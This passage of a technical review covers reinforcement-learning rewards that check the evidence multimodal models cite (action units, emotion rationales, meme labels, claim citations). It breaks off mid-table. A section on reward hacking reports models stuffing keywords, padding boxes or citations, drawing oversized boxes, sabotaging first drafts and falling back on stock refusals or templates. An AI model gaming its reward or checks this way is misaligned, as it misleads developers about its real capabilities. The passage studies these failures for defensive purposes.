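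*E-MRL* allows a tolerance of one slice because the reference outlines may be inaccurate. For boxes, a developer could ask two experts to mark the same images and set the threshold below their usual agreement. With a stricter threshold, the model would have to learn one expert's drawing habits to earn the reward.

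## Emotions, hateful memes and factual claims: checking the cues and sources the model names

Unlike a scratch, the evidence for an emotion is usually spread over the whole face, so in Facial-R1, Wu and colleagues have the model list muscle movements instead of drawing a box. A list can also suit other tasks, such as naming the sentences that prove a claim. But the people who write the reference lists may disagree about what belongs on them, and they disagree more about some tasks than others.

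### Muscle movements as evidence for an emotion

These movements, called action units, come from the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Each has a number. Unit 12, for example, is a pull at the corners of the lips. A single unit is rarely enough to identify the emotion. In the list that Wu and colleagues use, a lowered brow can indicate anger or sadness, and a raised inner brow can indicate sadness, fear or surprise.

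One example shows how misidentifying a facial action unit can lead to the wrong emotion. The reference for an angry face lists a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the eyebrows as raised and answered "surprise". After training, it named all four units and answered "anger".

Training began with 300 supervised examples written by GPT-4o-mini. In reinforcement learning, the model could then earn up to one point each for the F1 score of its action units, the right emotion and the right format. To see what each reward contributed, Wu and colleagues removed one reward at a time and trained for 600 steps. They tested emotion recognition on RAF-DB, a set of everyday photographs, and action unit detection on DISFA, a set of annotated video frames.

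| Rewards | Emotion accuracy (RAF-DB) | Action-unit F1 (DISFA) |
|---|---|---|
| Units, label and format | 85.7% | 60.4% |
| Label and format | 76.9% | 43.1% |
| Units and format | 68.9% | 58.9% |
| Units and label | 71.6% | 60.0% |

The second row is a label-only control because it lacks only the check on the units. Adding that check raised emotion accuracy by 8.8 points.

Without the label reward (third row), the model named the units almost as well as before, but its emotion accuracy fell by 16.8 points. It apparently still had to learn which combinations of units go with which emotion.

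The 8.8 points may overstate the lasting benefit. The fully trained model reached 92.1% on RAF-DB, so the models in the table were still improving when training stopped, and part of the gain may have come from the check on the units making learning faster. A version trained on supervised examples alone scored 81.2%, more than the label-only control. Removing the format reward lowered accuracy more than removing the unit reward did but hardly changed the F1, so accuracy in this experiment depended on more than how well the model read faces.

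### The same comparison with other references

Two later studies also trained a label-only version. *TAG* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model draw up to three boxes around the parts of the face that supported its answer. The reference boxes came from an automatic detector of action units. Each drawn box's score is its highest IoU with the box of any active unit. If the detector found two active units and the model's three boxes score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the reward is 0.6, the average of the best two. The model doesn't have to identify which unit a box shows.

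*ActFER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to list the units, as in Facial-R1. The training photographs had no human annotations of the units, so one large model described each face in words and a second inferred the units from the description.

| Study | Source of the reference units | Emotion accuracy, label only | Emotion accuracy, with units | Evidence score, label only | Evidence score, with units |
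|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | annotated face datasets | 76.9% | 85.7% | 43.1% (F1) | 60.4% (F1) |
| Lin and colleagues | automatic detector | 90.2% | 92.8% | 43.5% (IoU) | 60.2% (IoU) |
| Liu and colleagues | language models | 69.1% | 68.8% | 47.8% (F1) | 50.1% (F1) |

In all three studies, the check improved the evidence, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of almost nine points to a slight loss. The gains were smaller where the references were less direct, which would make sense if models learn little from bad references. But the studies also used different models, training schedules and test images, so reference quality may not be the reason. In *ActFER*, the unit reward did raise the average F1 for emotions from 61.5% to 62.7%. This average gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones, so the reward may have helped with the rare ones.

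Label-only training slightly worsened the evidence in both of the later studies. In *TAG*, rewarding the label and format after supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 89.0% to 90.2% but lowered the boxes' average IoU from 46.7% to 43.5%. In *ActFER*, the F1 for the units fell from 48.6% to 47.8%.

A reward based on an automatic detector might teach the model to copy that detector's mistakes. Lin and colleagues therefore measured the boxes again with a second detector not used in training. The average IoU was 61.8%, about the same as with the first detector, so the model had not merely learned to copy the first detector's mistakes.

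They also tried rewarding the names of the units instead of the boxes. Accuracy on RAF-DB was 92.3% with names and 92.8% with boxes. A developer who has a list of units but no boxes may therefore lose little, at least in label accuracy.

### When a model has to check the explanation

Action units cover only the face, but in a video the tone of voice and the words also matter. Large datasets usually record the emotion without a reference explanation, so a rule has nothing to compare the model's reasons with.

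Rha, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier*, use a model judge instead. In one example of the problem they wanted to solve, a model trained only on labels and format described a woman as surprised or confused and then correctly answered "happy".

The judge is a small text classifier that labels the emotion conveyed by each sentence of the explanation. The reward is the share of sentences that match the true emotion, leaving out neutral ones such as descriptions of clothing. If the true emotion is happiness and an explanation has one neutral sentence, two happy ones and one about surprise, the reward is 2/3. When the true emotion is neutral, the share is calculated over all sentences.

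The table compares this reward with a label-and-format reward on two sets of video clips. Consistency is the share of responses whose explanation conveys the same emotion as the answer, according to GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model and test set | Accuracy, label and format | Accuracy, with the judge | Consistency, label and format | Consistency, with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, MAFW | 56.8% | 57.5% | 41.0% | 68.6% |
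| 0.5 billion, DFEW | 66.2% | 67.3% | 48.7% | 73.1% |
| 7 billion, MAFW | 65.4% | 65.2% | 55.2% | 73.1% |
| 7 billion, DFEW | 76.7% | 75.8% | 60.7% | 73.5% |

Consistency rose by 13 to 28 points, while accuracy hardly changed. Part of the increase recovered consistency lost during label-only training. On MAFW, the small model's consistency was 70.7% after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

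Like the text-only judge that Jia and colleagues used, this one can't tell a real smile from an invented one. The check therefore applies the label a second time, to the explanation, and adds no information about what is in the clip. Human ratings fit this limit. Twenty people rated explanations from the new model and from an earlier one trained on answers and format, all taken from responses that gave the right emotion. The new model averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the earlier one 3.42, a much smaller difference than the gain in consistency.

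A rule can check a model's written explanation of an error if the developer planted that error. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains a model to judge descriptions of emotions, changes a description in a known way. A program then scores the model's answer by the words it shares with a reference that lists the wrong words and the words they replaced. The program rewards the correction only if the model's overall judgement is right, which is a form of gating. When the error is an omission, many wordings could repair it, so the program also uses a language encoder to measure similarity of meaning.

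### Hateful memes: finer labels and firmer decisions

A meme combines a picture with a short text, and often neither is hateful on its own. Reference explanations are scarce for memes too. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) evaluated explanations on only one of its three datasets, because the other two had no human-written ones.

They first showed that ordinary GRPO works poorly on this task. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to explain each meme before giving a verdict, and rewarded the answer and format. Its F1 on the HatefulMemes dataset was 74.5%, compared with 75.0% for the same model after supervised fine-tuning to give only the verdict. GRPO also scored lower than this fine-tuning on the other two datasets, and with a 3-billion-parameter model the gap on HatefulMemes was 8.5 points.

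Mei and colleagues give two reasons: the model's explanations often missed the group under attack or the rule that the meme broke, and a yes-or-no reward gave the model too little information to correct this. They compare the task with training a human moderator, who studies a detailed policy before judging cases.

Their method has three parts:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a policy manual and learns finer labels, such as the type of attack and the group it targets.
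- In the first half of reinforcement learning, the model practises only on the finer labels. In the second half, these make up half of the questions and yes-or-no verdicts the other half.
- An extra reward depends on how certain the model is of its answer after writing the explanation.

The extra reward depends on entropy, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as its probability spreads over several answers. A right answer earns the full bonus of 0.2 if the entropy is at most 0.1, which with two possible answers means the model is about 98% certain. The bonus falls to zero at an entropy of 0.5, or about 80% certainty. For wrong answers, the extra reward rises with entropy, from -0.05 for a confident error to 0.2 for an uncertain one. A right answer still earns more than any wrong one because the correct label is worth a full point.

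The table shows results on HatefulMemes as the three parts are added one at a time. A language model scored the explanations from 0 to 10 by comparing them with the human ones.

| Training | Hateful or not (F1) | Type of attack (F1) | Target group (F1) | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.5% | 61.2% | 64.5% | 5.2 |
| With the policy manual | 75.8% | 70.8% | 70.2% | 5.6 |
| And finer labels first | 78.4% | 74.3% | 76.1% | 5.8 |
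| And the certainty reward | 81.1% | 75.6% | 77.2% | 6.2 |

The full method also beat GRPO by about 5.5 points on each of the other two datasets. It beat the best earlier system, which uses similar memes as a guide and gives no explanation, by about one point on each dataset. Explaining first therefore no longer reduced accuracy, but it raised accuracy only slightly above that system's.

The certainty reward doesn't check whether an explanation is true. If the model names the wrong group and is then certain that the meme is hateful, it still gets the full bonus if the verdict is right. Mei and colleagues defend entropy as a stand-in for reasoning quality because it correlated at −0.78 with the judge's scores. But they calculated the correlation from the average results of different training runs. It therefore shows that better-trained models tend to be more certain, but not that a model's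 more certain explanations are its better ones.

People also rated the explanations. Average helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 1.6 with GRPO to 2.2 with the full method. The verdict followed from the explanation in 96% of cases with GRPO and 100% with the full method. Inconsistency was already rare under GRPO, so most of the room for improvement was in the content of the explanations.

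### Is a finer label evidence?

A finer label such as "mocks a religious group" gives a moderator more information than "hateful" and is harder to guess. A model that bases its verdict on one offensive word will often get the target wrong, so finer labels can discourage shortcuts, as adding more classes can.

It makes more sense to treat rewards for finer meme labels as label rewards with more classes, because these labels don't point to anything in the meme. An observer can confirm the movement an action unit describes without deciding which emotion it expresses, but an annotator who says that a meme mocks a group has already made most of the judgement that it is hateful. In *ExPO-HM*, the finer labels and the verdicts are also answers to separate questions, so the attack type isn't the stated reason for the verdict.

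The dataset in *HarmTrace* (2026) comes closer to recording evidence. For a harmful meme, annotators record the target's category and name, any words that mention the target, and boxes around any places it appears. A program can compare those words and boxes with the model's. But they only show whom the meme is about, not why it is harmful, since a friendly meme can mention the same person.

The ablation does not measure how much the finer labels helped, because the GRPO version in the first row also had them in both stages of training. Mei and colleagues come closer with another comparison, in which they varied the supervised stage and then gave every version the full reinforcement learning. The model reached an F1 of 73.5% after supervised training on yes-or-no labels and 78.9% after training on finer labels without the policy manual. Training on human explanations, which cost more to collect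 than the finer labels, led to only a slightly higher F1 of 79.2%.

Some developers check only an explanation's form, as the *Skyra* team did with inspections. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a study of hateful and propagandistic memes, rewards explanations of around 100 words.

### Factual claims: paying for the label only with its sources

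Veri-R1, the claim verification model by He and colleagues, works with text alone, but its task resembles checking the claim in a captioned photograph. The model may search a collection of texts up to three times. It then answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and lists the numbers of the passages it relied on. The reward is

R = 2 · label · w + overlap + format

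The overlap is the IoU between the cited and reference passages. The weight w is 1 if the model cites all of the reference evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. For claims with insufficient evidence, w is always 1.

Suppose a claim is true and the reference lists three passages. With the right label and format, the model earns 4 points for citing exactly those three. Adding one irrelevant passage lowers the overlap to 0.75 and the total to 3.75. Citing only two of the three earns 1 for format, 0.67 for overlap and 1 for the label, a total of 2.67. Citing only one earns nothing for the label and 1.33 in total, the same as a wrong label with the same citation. If the reference has only two passages, citing one of them covers exactly half, so the label again earns nothing.

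The table compares a 3-billion-parameter model before and after this training. In the last two columns, an answer counts only if the label and the cited evidence are both correct, although the evidence requirement is looser for claims with insufficient information. The training claims came from the first two datasets.

| Test set | Right label, before | Right label, after | Label and evidence, before | Label and evidence, after |
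|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6% | 61.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 31.7% |
| FEVER | 62.8% | 69.6% | 19.0% | 49.1% |
| SciFact | 54.4% | 63.4% | 22.8% | 38.8% |
| HoVer | 62.3% | 63.7% | 46.3% | 53.7% |

On FEVER, the share of correct labels that came with the correct evidence rose from 30% to 71%. The trained model got both the label and the evidence right 49.1% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o gave more correct labels.

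Much of this improvement came from practice in searching. He and colleagues also trained a version with the same reward but gave it the relevant passages during training instead of letting it search. In the FEVER test, where this version had to search for itself, it got both the label and the evidence right for only 30.1% of claims.

Two ablations each removed one of the evidence checks. Without the overlap reward, the model's evidence score rose for about 40 steps and then declined, probably because the weight w doesn't penalise extra citations and so only the overlap reward discourages a long list. Without the weight, models less often gave the right label together with all the reference evidence. In one of the two models tested, the share of responses that cited all the reference evidence also fell sharply after 60 steps.

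Each ablation removed one evidence check but kept the other, so neither is a label-only control. Their metrics cover the evidence, or the label and evidence together, but not the label alone. The results are a good reason to use both checks if the citations matter, but they don't show that either check makes the labels more accurate.

The exception for insufficient evidence may also influence which label the model prefers. If the model can't find the passages, "not enough information" is the only answer that can still earn the label reward. Claims with insufficient evidence account for about 60% of the gain in the combined score on EX-FEVER, but only about 5% on FEVER, so the exception can't explain the improvement in general.

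### Who supplies the reference, and who might dispute it

For factual claims, annotators list evidence passages that anyone can read. People can usually agree on whether a passage supports a claim, but the lists may be incomplete, as in *FEVER*. Under Veri-R1's reward, a model that relies on a passage missing from the list can lose the whole label reward as well as the reward for matching the listed evidence.

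Coders label action units by following a manual that describes visible facial movements. They may disagree about a slight movement, but the question is narrow. Replacing the coders with a detector or a language model is a larger risk because its errors become part of the reward.

The emotion label is easier to dispute than the units. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists variation between people and contexts as one of the field's core challenges. Psychologists also disagree about which emotions to include. One common scheme has six basic emotions, of which only happiness is clearly pleasant, while another divides pleasant feelings into amusement, awe, contentment and excitement. A model can therefore name every movement correctly and still get no label reward for an answer that would be correct under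 another scheme.

Whether a meme counts as hateful, and for what reasons, depends on a policy. Mei and colleagues note that an expression can be harmless in one setting and offensive in another, and that their model's output depends on the policy it learned. A platform can decide such cases for its own purposes by writing a rule. The model is then rewarded for following that platform's rule, and another platform may need different labels.

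These differences affect how strictly a developer should tie the label reward to the evidence. For factual claims, requiring the model to name the reference passages is reasonable if the lists of passages are nearly complete. For memes, requiring it to match the recorded attack type would sometimes deny the reward for a correct verdict, because the model and the annotator can reasonably choose different categories. Partial credit, or a separate task for the finer labels as in *ExPO-HM*, carries less of that risk.

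## How models game the evidence check

An evidence check is open to reward hacking if a model can raise its score without examining the image. Researchers have caught models doing this in several ways. Rules can close most of these loopholes, but those rules have drawbacks.

### An evidence check that increased hacking

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The study compares three rewards:

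- The "outcome-only" reward depends on whether the model answers or refuses.
- The "answer-aware" reward gives this choice less weight and adds points for words shared with a reference answer.
- The "evidence-aware" reward also adds points for naming things that the image shows.

The main text describes the outcome-only reward as scoring only the structure of a response, but under the formulas in the appendix, the reward also depends on whether the question is risky. Refusing a risky question earns 3 points and answering it loses 3, while answering a harmless question earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. This favours refusal, because refusing earns more on average whenever the chance of risk is greater than one in three.

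The outcome-only reward also does not depend on what the answer says, and it subtracts 0.01 points per word. On a harmless question, a vague six-word answer therefore earns 1.54 points, while a correct 100-word answer earns 0.60. The outcome-only reward is close to a label-only reward if the label is the choice between answering and refusing, but the answer-aware reward is closer if the label is the answer itself.

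After training, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the responses using the image, the risk category and a reference response. It counted needless refusals and generic answers, among other things, as hacking. The table shows the share of responses counted as hacking, which the study calls the reward hacking rate.

| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
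| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, checked by keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Checking the answer lowered the rate at every size, and adding the evidence check raised it by 2.2 to 3.4 points. The test had 320 questions, so 2.2 points is about seven responses. Chance could explain any one of these differences but is less likely to explain all four. When the researchers added borderline questions to both training and testing, the gap for the smallest model grew to about six points (30.6% and 36.7%).

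Yao and colleagues conclude that training creates new failures instead of just leaving old ones in place. Their main measure, the newly rewarded failure rate, is the hacking rate among responses that earn more reward than the model's response before reinforcement learning. In several runs it was higher than the overall hacking rate. But the measure doesn't account for whether the earlier response had the same fault, so it can't show that a failure is new.

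Their direct comparison is more convincing. The judge scored the responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10. The largest model's response got worse on 54.9% of questions with the outcome-only reward and on 26.4% with the answer-aware reward. The average score rose by 0.22 points with the answer-aware reward.

### Naming objects without using them

For the keyword check, another model had listed about 19 visible things in each training image. The program gave up to 0.75 points for mentioning them, and half of that for mentioning a quarter of them. It could not check whether the words were relevant to the answer, so a stock refusal that adds "the image contains knives" gets some credit for the knives. The researchers think the models learned to insert such words, a behavior they call keyword stuffing.

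This reward already included an obvious remedy, a penalty of up to 1.6 points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. But the penalty also applies to accurate descriptions that use different words. If the list for the metal part contains "scratch", a model that writes "thin bright line" loses reward. The penalty may therefore have made some responses worse, and the study doesn't test it separately from the bonus, so keyword stuffing may not be the whole explanation.

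A model judge can check the meaning instead. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues had a judge rate whether the image supported the main claims in the response. This lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable.

That is plausible, but the study used the keyword rule only on the safety questions and the judge only on the charts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the checker. Qwen3-VL-235B was also the judge in both chart training and the final evaluation, so the models may partly have learned what that judge accepts. No people rated the responses. A judge also needs far more computation than a keyword rule. The researchers suggest a gate like PEARL's as an alternative.

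### Drawing too many boxes

A reward that counts only the best match to each reference box does not penalize extra boxes. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that marks regions before answering multiple-choice questions. All the versions in the paper's table also had rewards for the answer and format.

| Reward for boxes | Accuracy | Average IoU |
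|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 27.2% |
| Each reference box has a match (recall) | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Each drawn box has a match (precision) | 45.4% | 20.6% |
| Both | 50.4% | 44.0% |

When rewarded only for recall, the model kept listing boxes and never reached an answer. It left out some of the objects when rewarded only for precision. Compared with giving no reward for boxes, rewarding both raised accuracy by 12 points on one benchmark, but by only about three points on each of two others.

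*SpatialThinker* (Batra, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse on spatial questions. The reward paired the model's boxes with the reference boxes and averaged the quality of the pairs, ignoring any unpaired boxes. Adding it cut accuracy from 74.9% to 23.7%, as the model filled its responses with invented objects.

A second reward for the right number of objects and relations brought accuracy back to 61.7%. The model still tended to describe the whole scene, so Batra and colleagues limited the reference to objects relevant to the question and rewarded boxes only when the answer was right. Accuracy then reached 76.3%, only 1.4 points higher than with no box reward. The final design looks better across 14 benchmarks, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored about three points higher than a version rewarded only for answer and format.

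The loophole can also be in a standard scoring program. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter model a list of object names, some of them absent from the image, and asked it to box every object present. They rewarded mean average precision, a common detection score. The program that calculates this score skips categories absent from the image, so boxes for missing objects did not lower the reward. After training, the model scored 11.8% on a set of everyday photographs, down from 14.2%.

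Shen and colleagues then reduced the reward when the model drew more boxes than there were objects, multiplying it by the number of objects divided by the number of boxes. The score rose to 21.1%. They warn that this rule makes models more cautious and can slightly lower recall. Recall still rose in their results, but for the largest model it rose by only one point, while precision rose by 17.

Rules about the number of boxes need a complete reference. If the inspector recorded one scratch and the model finds a second real one, the box-count factor halves its reward. Even a precision term can miss duplicates, because five nearly identical boxes around one scratch all match its reference box. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) therefore lets each reference box match only one drawn box and counts the other four against the model. This rule also penalizes a model that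 reasonably marks a long scratch in two pieces.

### Boxes that are too large, and other ways to hedge

A box around the whole scan gets the full coverage reward in MedForge, which detects edited scans. Chen and colleagues chose coverage because they wanted the reasoning to start from the right region and did not need exact borders. IoU penalises the extra area, but a threshold can still make a large box the safer choice. Suppose the correct box for the scratch is one of two adjacent areas of equal size, and the model can't tell which. A box around one area is right half the time, while a box around both has an IoU of 0.5 in either case and so always passes a threshold of 0.5.

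Some developers subtract points for large boxes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists a box-size penalty among the remedies for inflated boxes. *GroundAnything* (2026) averages its score over three thresholds, the strictest at 0.95, and subtracts a little for duplicates and for large boxes that the reference doesn't support. A penalty on size alone would be a mistake in inspection, where a stain may cover half the part. As described earlier, high thresholds are a problem because two inspectors may not agree that closely.

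*TimeThink* (2026) reports that models gamed two rewards for time intervals, one based on a threshold and the other on an average over all the reference intervals. Rewarding overlap with the best-matching interval worked better, but under that reward a model that finds one forged segment gains nothing from finding another.

*VideoTemp-o3* (2026) penalizes poor intervals to discourage arbitrary guesses. If leaving out the interval carries no penalty, such a scheme can train a model to omit the evidence when it is uncertain.

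A model can also game a reward for improvement by starting with a worse answer. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that draws a first box and then corrects it. When the correction was rewarded by its gain in IoU, the first box's IoU eventually fell towards zero. Improving from 0.7 to 0.8 earns only 0.1, while improving from 0 to 0.8 earns 0.8. The full method prevents this by also rewarding the first box and comparing the final one with a separate model's box, which requires running that model on the training images.

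### Fixed templates

A template is a response that earns reward whatever the image shows. Yao and colleagues built an extreme case, in which one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other responses lost 1 point. They trained models of three sizes with three algorithms. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67% for the smallest model to 46% for the largest.

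The template was the best possible response under this reward, and GRPO was the slowest to reach high rewards. The researchers recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable, but its advantage may just be slower learning, which would also delay the benefits of a good reward.

Comparing the response with a reference answer lowers the reward for a template, since a stock refusal shares few words with a real answer, but it requires a reference for every question. When the evidence is a position, a fixed interval can also serve as a template if nearly every forged segment starts at 1.2 seconds, as in the *VidForensics-M1* samples. The developer can easily vary the position in constructed forgeries, but not in real defects, which may usually occur in the same place.

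Adding more rules to the reward can also lead models to give stock answers. Batra and colleagues observed that when a reward was designed to supervise every detail, models settled on templates that scored well on each component, and accuracy fell partway through training.

### Measuring the true quality of the evidence

In the studies above, researchers inferred hacking from test scores, odd responses or a judge's opinion. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate how good the stated evidence is. A text model with 4 billion parameters explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features, such as the user's role. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so the program can try them all and find which features determined the decision. The true score is the F1 of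 the cited features, with deductions for a wrong decision or excessive length.

Each run trained the model for 150 steps, using either the exact score or one of seven types of weakened checker as the reward. The exact score measured progress in every run and started at 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| What the checker rewarded | True score after training |
|---|---|
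| The exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The right decision only | 0.714 |
| Features that together are enough to fix the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall of the relevant features, without precision | 0.692 |
| The exact score with 5% random errors per feature | 0.821 |
| The same with 15% errors | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| The same with 30% errors | 0.641 |
| The exact score under rules with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
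| The exact score with some features merged into groups | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| The exact score, with a language model reading off the cited features | 0.865 |

The third checker tests whether the cited features determine the decision regardless of the other features. Adding irrelevant features never makes a passing response fail, so the model learned to add them. In one response it cited eight features when three determined the decision, which gives an F1 of about 0.55. At the end of the first run, this checker gave a score of 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The recall-only checker gave 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

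The second checker rewards only the label. The model already made the right decision in nearly every response, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal and the quality of the evidence hardly changed. Evidence quality can still fall by chance. When the researchers repeated the experiments with different software, one label-only run ended 0.094 below the exact-reward version, about as far below as a run with padded evidence.

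Using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm, but this was a single run, and the judge only identified which features the explanation cited, while a program did the scoring. A judge that has to decide whether a mark is a scratch or a reflection could more easily make mistakes.

Padding lowered the true score in all ten runs of the repeated experiments, by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiments. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller drop, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, but none accounted for it. The evidence that padding lowers the true score is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it does so, and it covers only text models of about this size.

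Arunkumar and colleagues advise adding a precision term to any reward for sufficient or complete evidence, but padding can still score well with one. On real access policies outside the training data, the model that had learned to cite nearly everything had the highest F1 of any version tested (0.779), because many of the features there were relevant. Developers should therefore look at precision separately. As with *FEVER*, precision also looks worse than it is when the reference evidence is incomplete.

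They also recommend testing the checker before training. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two, counting ties as half. The rate was 50% for the label-only checker, the same as chance, and 21% for the one that rewarded sufficient features. For the metal part, a developer could write responses with an exact box, a box around the whole photograph, ten scattered boxes and a box on a reflection, and see how the program ranks them. This is quick and requires no training, but it finds only the loopholes that the developer thinks to write examples for.

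## Whether correct evidence shows why the model chose its label

Even a check without loopholes only compares the evidence with a reference. Suppose the model labels the scratched part "defective" and draws an exact box around the scratch. That response can have three separate properties:

- The box is correct, because it matches the inspector's box.
- The box agrees with the label, because a scratch is a reason to call a part defective.
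- The label depended on what the box shows, so the model would have answered "sound" if the scratch had not been there.

An evidence-checking reward tests whether the box is correct, and a consistency reward tests whether it agrees with the label. Nobody can tell from a single response whether the label depended on the evidence in the box, a property called faithfulness, because that requires knowing what the model would have done with a different photograph.

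### Full reward without using the box

In the earlier factory example, a yellow lamp lights nearly all the defective parts and a white lamp lights the sound ones. Suppose one model bases its label on the scratch, while another bases its label on the lamp and has separately learned to box the most scratch-like mark whenever it answers "defective".

| Photograph | Model that judges by the scratch | Model that judges by the lamp |
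|---|---|---|
| Scratched part, yellow lamp | "defective", box on the scratch | "defective", box on the scratch |
| Sound part, white lamp | "sound", no box | "sound", no box |
| Scratched part with the scratch edited out, yellow lamp | "sound", no box | "defective", box on another mark |
| Scratched part, white lamp | "defective", box on the scratch | "sound", no box |

Nearly all the training photographs are like those in the first two rows, where both models earn the full reward whether the program adds, gates or redistributes the scores. Only the last two rows show the difference between the models.

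Asking for the box before the label allows the label to depend on the box, but it doesn't solve the problem because the model still has access to the whole photograph, including the light from the lamp, when it writes the label.

### Hiding or changing the evidence

The simplest way to test whether the label depends on the cited region is to hide that region and see whether the label changes. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) hid the regions that received the most attention inside a model, rather than boxes the model wrote. On V\* Bench, which asks about small details in large images, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Hiding the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. This control is necessary because a blank patch is unusual and might change an answer wherever it is. For the metal part, the label should stay the same when a tester hides an equal area of plain metal.

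The test can also miss real dependence. If a part has two scratches, hiding one may leave the label unchanged even though the model judges by scratches. *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) describes this problem in an agent with a tool that finds relevant regions. When the researchers hid the tool's first choice, the tool picked the next best region and the score hardly changed. They then hid the exact region the agent had used, in 77 cases, and the agent's Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, worsened by 0.029.

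A tester can also replace the scratch with plain metal. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object from the picture in each of about 5,300 test examples, some of which shared a picture. It then compared eight models' answers before and after the edit, measuring the change as half the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities. If removing the scratch lowers the probability of "defective" from 0.95 to 0.30 and raises that of "sound" by the same amount, the change is 0.65.

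The main score is the correlation between this change and whether the model's explanation mentions the object. A model can't raise this score by mentioning every object, because mentions that never vary can't correlate with the change. A simpler score counts a failure only when the top answer changes and the explanation omits the object. If removing the object changes 5% of answers, a model that never mentions the object still scores 95%.

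The explanations sometimes omitted an object whose removal changed the probabilities a lot, and mentioned one whose removal made little difference. They matched the effects of removing objects more closely when the model answered first and explained afterwards than when it reasoned first. The answer therefore does not always depend on the evidence stated before it.

The researchers also passed pictures through the editor without removing anything, which changed the answers less than removing objects did. In a manual check of 141 examples, however, 17 had a faulty edit or a wrong description of the edit.

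A stricter test changes the decisive cue so that the correct answer changes too. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 687 pairs of images. In one pair, for example, the weight marked on an object changes from 8 kg to 4 kg. The "collapse rate" is the share of pairs where a model gives the same answer to both images, counting only pairs where it gets at least one right. The rate was 53.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5.8% for GPT-5.5 and 2.9% for Kimi K2.6.

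A model can change its answer between the two images and still be wrong. Kimi K2.6 answered correctly for both images in only 41.6% of pairs, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5.5. Zhu and colleagues also tested five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning to use image tools. These models' collapse rates ranged from 42.6% to 53.0%, so learning to inspect an image more closely brought at most a modest improvement.

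### Better evidence with little more dependence

Some models zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, whose training rewarded zooming without checking the chosen region. The researchers replaced each enlarged region with one from the wrong place and kept the written reasoning. Accuracy on V\* Bench fell by only 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner. Accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points when they instead inserted mistakes into the written reasoning.

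They then trained a model with a reward for regions that contained enough information for a judge model to answer the question, and a bonus for small regions. On V\* Bench, the regions were sufficient in 75.9% of responses, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner. Yet replacing them with wrong regions lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points. On two sets of even larger images, the drops were 0.6 and 1.7 points, small enough to be due to chance.

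The evidence improved much more than the model's measured dependence on it. The test may understate this dependence because the written reasoning may already have described what the correct region showed, and the model could still see the original image.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, measured all three properties in a classification task. Their models decided whether an image was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home", and explained why. Judge models assessed whether the explanation fitted the image and whether it supported the label. To test whether the label depended on the cited evidence, the researchers used an image editor to weaken that evidence and checked whether the model's probability for its original label fell.

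The table gives averages over four models. Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Explanation fits the image | Probability of the label falls after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
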